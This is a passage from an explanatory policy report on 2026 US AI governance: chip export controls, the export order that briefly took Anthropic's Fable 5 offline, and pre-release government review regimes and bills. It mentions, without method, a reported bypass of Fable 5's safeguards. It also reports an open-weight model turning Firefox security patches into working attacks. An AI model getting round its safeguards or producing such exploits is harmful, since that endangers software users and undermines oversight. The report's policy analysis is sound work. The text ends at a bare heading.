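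The control still applies after the sale. A Malaysian company may need an American licence to resell its Nvidia chips to a Chinese one. The rules also cover many chips that companies make abroad with American technology, which matters because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most of Nvidia's chips.

Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, called a deemed export. If an American firm shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in Texas, the law treats this as an export to India. The regulation, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, determines the country by the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. An engineer who left Iran and became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign.

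BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers, often before it publishes a broader rule. For example, BIS sent notices to Nvidia and AMD in late August 2022, a few weeks before it issued the general chip controls that Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) describes.

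A letter can stop a shipment that is about to leave, but it is a poor way to make general policy because other companies can't read it to learn what the government will allow. It also gets less scrutiny. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July 2026 that such letters don't need sign-off from the three departments that review licence applications.

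### From exported chips to rented ones

The October 2022 controls covered China and a few other countries. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes that the rule also covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not open-weight models.

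The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the old rule until November 2026, so for 18 months companies were unsure which parts still applied. Quartz (2026) reported on one possible consequence, that Chinese AI companies might have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintained that companies headquartered in China had needed licences since 2023. Meanwhile, it had relaxed its policy on some direct sales to China, which it began to review case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

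Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries without importing any. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. A supplier now needs a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

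Computing power is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance. To rate a chip, BIS multiplies its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its rating is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The threshold is therefore about 760 chips:

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760

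That is about 95 servers with eight chips each. Since one such server can run DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to serve many users. Training is more difficult. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips with the same rating, which total about 32 million units, well over the limit.

A company can't avoid the rule by splitting its order among data centres that share their work, because BIS counts these together. It could rent from several unconnected ones, but training one large model across them would be much harder. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

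BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass the chips on. Buyers with American headquarters can qualify for an exception.

The Bureau of Industry and Security did not write these rules itself. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) that he had never seen this happen before.

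The same rule removed model weights from the control list. Chip controls are tighter than they were a year ago, but the United States has no standing export rule specifically for models.

### Whether chip controls work

Nobody knows how many controlled chips reach China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even the lowest figure is nearly five times the number DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. The range is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor or a main source of supply, and the estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

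The most specific evidence that the controls hurt concerns Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which usually leaves about six months between major releases. Moonshot expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The delay could be shorter than this worst-case forecast, because BIS may grant some licences and rentals below the threshold can continue.

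Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, and attributed this to export controls, a crackdown on distillation and the state of China's own chip industry. A nine-month gap might not be new, because it is within the range that the Singapore Consensus gave in August for open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

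Others think the controls have backfired. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that three years of chip controls forced China to develop cheaper models and its own hardware, and that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during that time. They also point out that after Washington approved limited sales of the H200, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it because it wanted them to create demand for Chinese chips, even though the H200 was better than the domestic chips available to them.

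The narrowing gap is weak evidence that the controls failed, because Chinese labs might have caught up faster without them. Beijing's reaction to the H200 is better evidence that China will accept slower progress now to make its own chips later, and American controls have probably made that policy easier to defend. But China still depends on foreign chips. If its labs had enough good chips at home, losing rented ones abroad would be unlikely to double the time between Moonshot's releases. The controls may well be slowing Chinese AI labs while helping Chinese chip makers.

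### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026. On 12 June it received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. From then on, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even one who lived in the United States or worked for the company. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

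Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, an account of the case by the law firm Spencer Fane. That was too little time to sort users by nationality, so the company switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted it to do so under a statute, through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Lutnick had given no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that if a minor bypass justified withdrawing a model, no developer could release a new one.

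### Competing explanations

The best-supported explanation for the order begins with a warning from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites several outlets' reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about Fable 5 the day before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the reported bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A person familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had previously told the company of a national security threat.

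Kessler denied that the order was "based on a phone call". He told the House committee that the government makes its own assessments, and named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that tests models. But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says researchers from that centre agreed that Fable 5's original and later safeguards were both extraordinarily strong. The two accounts don't strictly conflict, since strong safeguards can still have a gap. The American and British governments had also reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank.

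Another explanation is that officials feared Chinese access. In early June, Anthropic had added SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, to the partners with access to its Mythos models. Days before the wider order, the White House told Anthropic to remove the company over alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which cites Wired. Kim (2026), in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China*, relays a Washington Post report that officials had considered export controls earlier, after reviewing a list of 111 organisations with early access. Lutnick's letter fits this explanation, because he wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. But a worry about one Korean company doesn't explain a worldwide ban, especially once that company had lost its access.

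Critics suspected that the June order was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the order, but Sacks denied that it had any connection with the dispute.

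These explanations can all be partly true. The settlement dealt mostly with safeguards and future releases, which suggests that the reported bypass was a real concern and not only a pretext. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which makes a vendetta against Anthropic less likely to be the whole explanation. But the earlier dispute may well have made both sides trust each other less during those few hours on Friday.

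### Whether using a model is an export

Even if the danger was real, Lutnick's legal authority was uncertain. He relied on two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and an expert told Reuters that the department had never used it. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

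It is also unclear what Anthropic would have been exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the weights as one possibility. They are the clearest case of controlled technology, but customers of a hosted model never receive them, so a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees.

The model's answers might also be subject to control. The regulations count information as technology if someone needs it to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. That would support controlling those instructions, but it would not obviously support denying a foreign user help with a recipe unless the government could show that Anthropic's filters were unreliable.

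The remaining possibility, that access is itself an export, seems unlikely. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export, provided they did not transfer the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026, the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

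The government could reply that distillation blurs the distinction, because a rival with enough access to a model can copy some of its abilities without its weights. The *Harvard Law Review* essay disputes this by pointing to how the regulations treat ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States source code, the version programmers write, can be a deemed export. Giving them object code, the version a computer runs, is not, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

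Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The department lifted the order a week later.

BIS could have made its policy clearer with a public rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau use a temporary category on its control list to publish the technical features that concern it, so that every developer would know the limits. In a letter dated 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked whether unrestricted models had similar abilities and whether the department had tested all the models against the same standard (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026).

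### How Anthropic got its models back

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic's technical staff met officials in Washington almost every day. The government made its first concession on 26 June, in a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time, and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

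On 30 June the US lifted its export controls on both models. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help the government develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which also blocked more harmless coding requests than before.

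Anthropic published its own, more detailed list of promises. Before releasing any model that significantly advanced abilities relevant to national security, it would let the government test the model and its safeguards. It would tell officials quickly about serious safeguard bypasses and misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

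These promises are weaker than a law, but Anthropic has good reason to keep them. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. By September, Lutnick was satisfied with the result and told Axios, "We trust Anthropic" (*Lutnick*, 2026).

### Reactions abroad

The shutdown alarmed politicians in countries that rely on American models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against depending too much on American providers. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Al Carns, a British MP, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain were using Fable 5 when it went offline. Many of these politicians wanted "sovereign AI", meaning models and computing that their own countries control.

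Rival developers saw an opportunity to attract users who wanted independence from such controls. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download, and advertised that users could run it regardless of borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model a day later, built on one from China's Alibaba. The Japanese company Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Even Palantir, an American defence contractor, advised customers to use open-weight models to keep control of their own future.

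Graylin and Rosenwasser regard the three model announcements as responses to the order. The order could explain the advertising and perhaps the timing, but the companies must already have been developing the models, because training a frontier model takes more than a day. Five Democratic senators wrote in a letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) that the share price of a Chinese lab on an American blacklist roughly doubled after the shutdown. The increase reflects what investors expected, but is little evidence of whether customers changed models.

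Froman (2026), in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, describes foreign governments' choice between American models they could lose at any time and domestic or open models that are somewhat less capable. A sensible government might use the American model but keep a downloaded open one ready. That would limit the damage from another shutdown and give Washington less influence the next time it threatened one.

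### Nationality as a test of risk

One argument for using nationality is that export controls are mainly aimed at states, and a hostile government can order its citizens to cooperate or threaten their families. American prosecutors can also do little about someone in Moscow who uses a model, and officials can check nationality far more easily than intent. If a model could give military hackers a serious advantage, it might be right to exclude too many people for a few days while officials investigate.

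The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that Anthropic had judged the version without safeguards too risky for the public. If the safeguards were easy to defeat, the public version could pose much the same risk.

But this argument supports excluding people from a few hostile countries much better than excluding all foreigners. Suppose a service has 6 million foreign users, 90 of whom work for hostile intelligence services, and 80 of those agents are among its 200,000 users from the hostile countries. Barring all foreigners would shut out about 67,000 harmless people for each agent, while barring only users from the hostile countries would shut out about 2,500 for each agent but miss the other ten. In practice, both rules would catch fewer agents because agents would lie about their nationality.

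The objection that a nationality bar would exclude laboratory staff is also strong. As Rozenshtein points out, a bar could exclude some of the people best able to repair the fault that worried the government. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born, and conclude that a bar locks most of the labs' engineers out of their own models. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover. Lutnick accepted at least part of the objection about staff when he exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the Mythos 5 controls on 26 June.

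A nationality rule also creates work for every company that uses the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises businesses to find out which foreign employees and contractors can reach a controlled model, even indirectly. For example, an American bank might have built Fable 5 into a program that its staff in Mumbai use. To obey the order, the bank would have to find and block their access, even if they didn't know which model they were using.

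A nationality rule doesn't restrict domestic criminals. When an American fraudster in Ohio uses an American model, no foreigner receives anything, so export law doesn't apply. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality in June, a nurse in Toronto would have lost Fable 5 while that fraudster kept it. A foreign agent could also get around the rule by renting an American's account.

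Much of the disruption fell on allies. The organisations that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June were American, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for its foreign partners, some of which wanted the model to defend their own networks. The five senators warned that allies would avoid relying on American models if they could lose access without notice, and asked how the administration would avoid cutting off allied users and foreign employees who posed no risk. It is too early to know how many allies will turn away from American models, but the warning is plausible because hospitals and power companies need reliable suppliers.

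The November chip rule, like Anthropic's own ban on Chinese-controlled companies, depends on who owns or controls a corporate customer, not on any individual's nationality. This better fits the main concern, that a hostile government could control the customer. Cloud companies don't have to check the nationality of everyone who uses their chips, but they still have to find out who owns each customer.

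## Government review before release

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic promised to let the US government test its most capable models before release. That promise was voluntary and covers only Anthropic, but several governments now review models before release or want to. The reviews differ mainly in what officials can do when they find something dangerous.

### From notice to licence

| | What the developer must do | If officials do nothing | Examples |
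|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | Tell officials about the model | It may release the model | The EU's rule for models with systemic risk |
| **Voluntary testing** | Nothing, though it may offer early access | It may release the model | Britain's AI Security Institute, Executive Order 14409 |
| **Power to block** | Obey an order to stop | It may release the model | The European Commission's powers since August 2026, US export-control letters |
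| **Licence** | Get approval first | It must wait | China's filing system for public chatbots |

A quick and competent agency might reach the same decisions whether it has the power to block releases or must license each one. The two systems differ when the agency falls behind. Suppose developers finish 30 frontier models in a year and officials have the staff to examine 20. If officials only have the power to block releases, the other ten models reach the public unexamined. If every release needs a licence, those ten wait, even if all of them are harmless.

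Some proposals fall between these levels. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before selling them. This is stronger than voluntary testing, but it would not require the models to pass.

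### How Executive Order 14409 works

Executive Order 14409, issued on 2 June 2026, sets up voluntary testing. The tests cover only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

Much of the order is about defending computer systems. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal networks. It also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where AI companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate their searches for software flaws and decide which repairs to send out first. A separate section gave officials 60 days to design the review of new models.

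The review starts with a classified benchmark, a secret set of tests of how well a model can hack. Three bodies develop it and set the threshold: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, and the agency that protects civilian government networks. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model for the test, and publishing the tasks might reveal which attacks worry officials most. But outside researchers can't check whether the benchmark measures hacking ability well.

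A developer can then ask whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides after consulting other security officials and the president's science adviser.

If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before the public does, so public release could come long after the government's review period.

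The developer and the government choose the partners together, but the order contains no criteria for the choice and no procedure for settling a disagreement.

The section ends by stating that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This limits only what officials can do under that section, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers against Fable 5.

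The order also gives companies no new rights that they could enforce in court. A developer that disputes a designation, or a security firm left off the partner list, would need some other legal ground to sue.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

Officials intervened in a second release before they had finished designing the review. In late June, about two weeks after the Fable 5 order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. The restriction was temporary, since by August a version called GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's main model for ordinary users.

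The administration finished the framework at about the 60-day deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day. The official who confirmed this did not describe the framework's contents. More than a month later, the White House had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

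The framework was still unpublished in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed some of what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether participating companies may share their models with foreign governments. The last point matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' consent. A new American developer would also find it hard to prepare for a review whose terms it may not be allowed to read.

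Companies have continued to release models since August, including Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies limit the riskiest hacking abilities to approved users, much as the order describes. But Anthropic began doing so in April, before the order was issued, so the practice is weak evidence that the framework changed anyone's behaviour.

President Trump and six companies signed a separate, voluntary safety accord on 29 September, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which sell other developers' models through their clouds, did not sign.

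The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed a timetable with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December, each company should form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held an independent board committee meeting to review its compliance.

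These deadlines come from the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls nonbinding. The executive order doesn't mention them, and a company that misses one faces no penalty. A company could also meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on December 31, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company hires its own auditor, so the conflict of interest that weakened New York City's bias audits could arise here too.

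### Licensing in all but name

Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) similarly write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) instead presents the order as a way to advance American AI and strengthen cybersecurity.

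The text supports the government's position that the order does not create a licensing system. Such a system would require developers to apply, let the government refuse, and penalise those who went ahead anyway, and the order does none of these things. A developer could release a very capable hacking model without telling anyone and would not violate the order.

Officials' actions in June support the critics, because a request is barely voluntary when it comes from an official who can shut down a company's main product. According to David Sacks, the White House adviser, the Fable 5 order came after Anthropic had refused a request to fix or withdraw the model. OpenAI received a request while Fable 5 was still offline, and would have had good reason to think the same could happen to GPT-5.6.

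Still, the American system is closer to voluntary testing backed by a power to block releases than to licensing. Officials have to act to stop a release, whereas under a licensing system they could stop one by not answering the application. Their power to block might also not survive a lawsuit, because no court has decided whether export law covers the use of a hosted model.

This may be worse for the companies than a proper licence. A licensing statute would normally set out what a developer had to prove, how long the decision could take and how to appeal, but developers get none of this information from an unpublished framework and the threat of a private letter.

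### The NSA as author and judge

The NSA helps write the benchmark and set the threshold, and its director then decides which models cross it. If the threshold is too low, or the agency misreads a result, nobody outside the government can show the mistake.

The agency also has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign computer systems, so it can use a model that finds unknown flaws, but it can no longer exploit the flaws that the trusted partners repair. The order calls for limits on how the government uses a model during the review, but it leaves the details to the framework.

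One remedy would be for the government to publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. It could require a partner to run critical software, secure its own network and report the flaws it finds, without revealing anything about the benchmark. A small security company that was rejected would then know why.

Another remedy is to have independent assessors repeat the tests. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper on strengthening the order, calls for "verifiable evidence" to replace "institutional faith" in judging AI's high-stakes outputs, and repeating the tests independently would fit that position. The assessors would need security clearances, and someone would have to pay them.

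The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a proposal for a federal review by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, using private assessors, most of whom don't exist yet. It suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. It also warns that CAISI's capacity to keep up with new releases limits how strong a review can be.

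That capacity need not be enormous. If five developers each released a frontier model every two months, and each review took 30 days, CAISI would have two or three models under review at any time. Having CAISI rerun a sample of the NSA's tests would take even less capacity, and one agency would write the standard while another checked the result. Both agencies are in the executive branch, however, so this would not satisfy anyone who distrusts the whole branch.

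### China's filing system

China has come closest to a working licensing system for AI models. Its rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm before it offers the public a service that could influence public opinion. In practice, such services include nearly every general chatbot. The rules don't apply to models that a company uses only internally or doesn't offer to people in mainland China.

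The company first assesses itself or hires an assessor. A technical document from February 2024, which became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks to check. Eight concern political and social content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include breaches of business ethics, violations of privacy and other rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine.

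The tests have pass marks, which most Western rules for general-purpose models lack. The company writes at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 risks, draws a sample of at least 1,000, and must get acceptable answers to 90% of them. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set of questions it should answer. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything political. The company must also have people check at least 4,000 random items of training data, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

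The company then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, which can run its own tests on the model before the national office decides. Although this is legally called a filing, a company that needs one cannot open its service to the public without it. Baidu, for example, presented Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only at the end of August, after getting approval. The national office had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. An app built on a model that has already passed can usually just register with the provincial office.

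A government can review hundreds of AI services without stopping an industry, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot all grew under this system. It is much less clear whether a licence would catch a model capable of serious hacking, because checking whether a chatbot gives a forbidden answer is far easier than finding out whether it can break into a bank's computers. The 2024 document urges companies to pay attention to malicious software and biological weapons, but sets no pass mark for either.

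### The bills before Congress

American legislators have moved quickly towards giving the government power to block AI models. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, about seven weeks after its discussion draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In September, senators were negotiating a bill that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

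By early December, Hashim and colleagues had counted three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to legislators and that Politico published in October.

| Proposal | What it covers | Who tests | Control over release | State laws on frontier AI |
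|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SAFE AI Act** | Frontier models, before internal use as well as release | Government evaluators inside the company | The commerce secretary can block a model | Stronger ones survive |
| **MONITOR Act** | Advanced models | Independent organisations | The developer needs a licence | Stronger ones survive |
| **FRONTIER Act, revised** | Developers that spend heavily on AI research, in the July version | Independent organisations | The government can block a model, but sets no binding safety standards | Stronger ones survive |
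| **Anthropic's leaked draft** | Risks of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Outside evaluators that certify themselves | The Commerce Department must ask a court | Displaced |

As the column on state laws shows, the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the revised version would not. Advocacy groups had pushed for this, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined many of them in a letter urging the Senate to set a federal minimum that states could exceed. The change may have lost the bill votes, because Obernolte, its original Republican sponsor, has not formally signed on to the new version.

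The SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three, has sponsors from both parties. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, which matters because the July break-in at Hugging Face happened before any public release. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of its AI research, so it could in effect forbid the company from fully automating that research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

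*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that the bill would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in March 2027, government evaluators might not start work until September 2028, and by then developers could have replaced today's models several times.

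None of these bills is likely to become law before this Congress ends in January, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. A separate July bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power would help after a bad release but would not prevent one.

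Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports. Under a ban, unlike a licence, no test result would allow a developer to go ahead. A ban would still need a measurable definition of superintelligence, because officials would have to recognise a forbidden model before anyone finished building it.

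### What the developers have asked for

Companies that would need a licence have called for licensing before. According to CSIS, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models at the time of the first global AI safety summit, in 2023. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. This resembles a series of licences, although the companies would start by agreeing on the limits among themselves.

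OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but like training computation, it could miss gains such as o1's, which came from more computation after training.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill would make it difficult for the government to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators and would have to consider the harm that blocking the model might do. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected to the draft because it doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. State courts and legislatures could not suspend a model over catastrophic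 risk. Hashim concludes that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today.

A reasonable argument for involving a court is that the June letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger, and a judge would have asked for some. American courts can issue emergency orders within days, so involving one need not in itself stop the government from acting quickly. Requiring a full case and giving the expert agency's judgment no weight is harder to defend, because a judge would have to settle a technical dispute about a new model almost from scratch.

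Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for considerably more in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. He also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

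### Regulatory capture and delay

Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The term describes an industry that bends its regulator to its own advantage, for example by asking for rules that only large companies can afford. The suspicion is natural when the leading developers request regulation, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can pay for auditors and lawyers much more easily than a start-up.

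The usual answer to concerns about start-ups is to exempt them. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, defends the July bill by saying that it covered only developers with very large research budgets. This answers the concern fairly well, though a growing company would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to challenge the leading companies.

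The worry about lenient testing remains. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, predicted that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available" at the lowest price. Government evaluators would have no client to please, but some might hope for a job at the company they inspect, and an administration could use them against a developer it disliked. Published standards and a right of appeal would make both kinds of abuse easier to spot.

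Delay is the industry's more practical objection. When officials were drafting Executive Order 14409, companies argued that a longer review period would slow their releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. With a 30-day review, a hospital that could have used a better model in May gets it in June. The review also gives rivals time to catch up, which shortens the developer's lead by a third if they are three months behind and by about a twelfth if they are a year behind.

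A review slows a developer less if work can continue during it. Suppose a company needs four months to build each generation of its models. A 30-day review before public release makes every model a month late, but the delays don't accumulate because the company builds the next model during the review.

Amodei's proposed wait would have a larger effect because the company could not use its new model to build the next. If it could do nothing else useful during those 60 to 90 days, each generation would take six or seven months, and the company would finish three or four generations in two years instead of six. Amodei favors this because he wants development to slow down, but it would put companies that obeyed the rule at a serious disadvantage if a competitor abroad ignored it.

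## Open-weight release and copying

A review before release matters most for an open-weight model, because nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. *Open-weight models*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reports that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security repairs for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six of its releases. Firefox's developers publish the code of a repair before users receive the update, and anyone who studies that code can work out what was wrong.

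A host that noticed customers doing this could refuse the requests or close the accounts. Z.ai cannot monitor or withdraw downloaded copies, and the people who have them can train them further on examples of attacks.

### How far open models are behind

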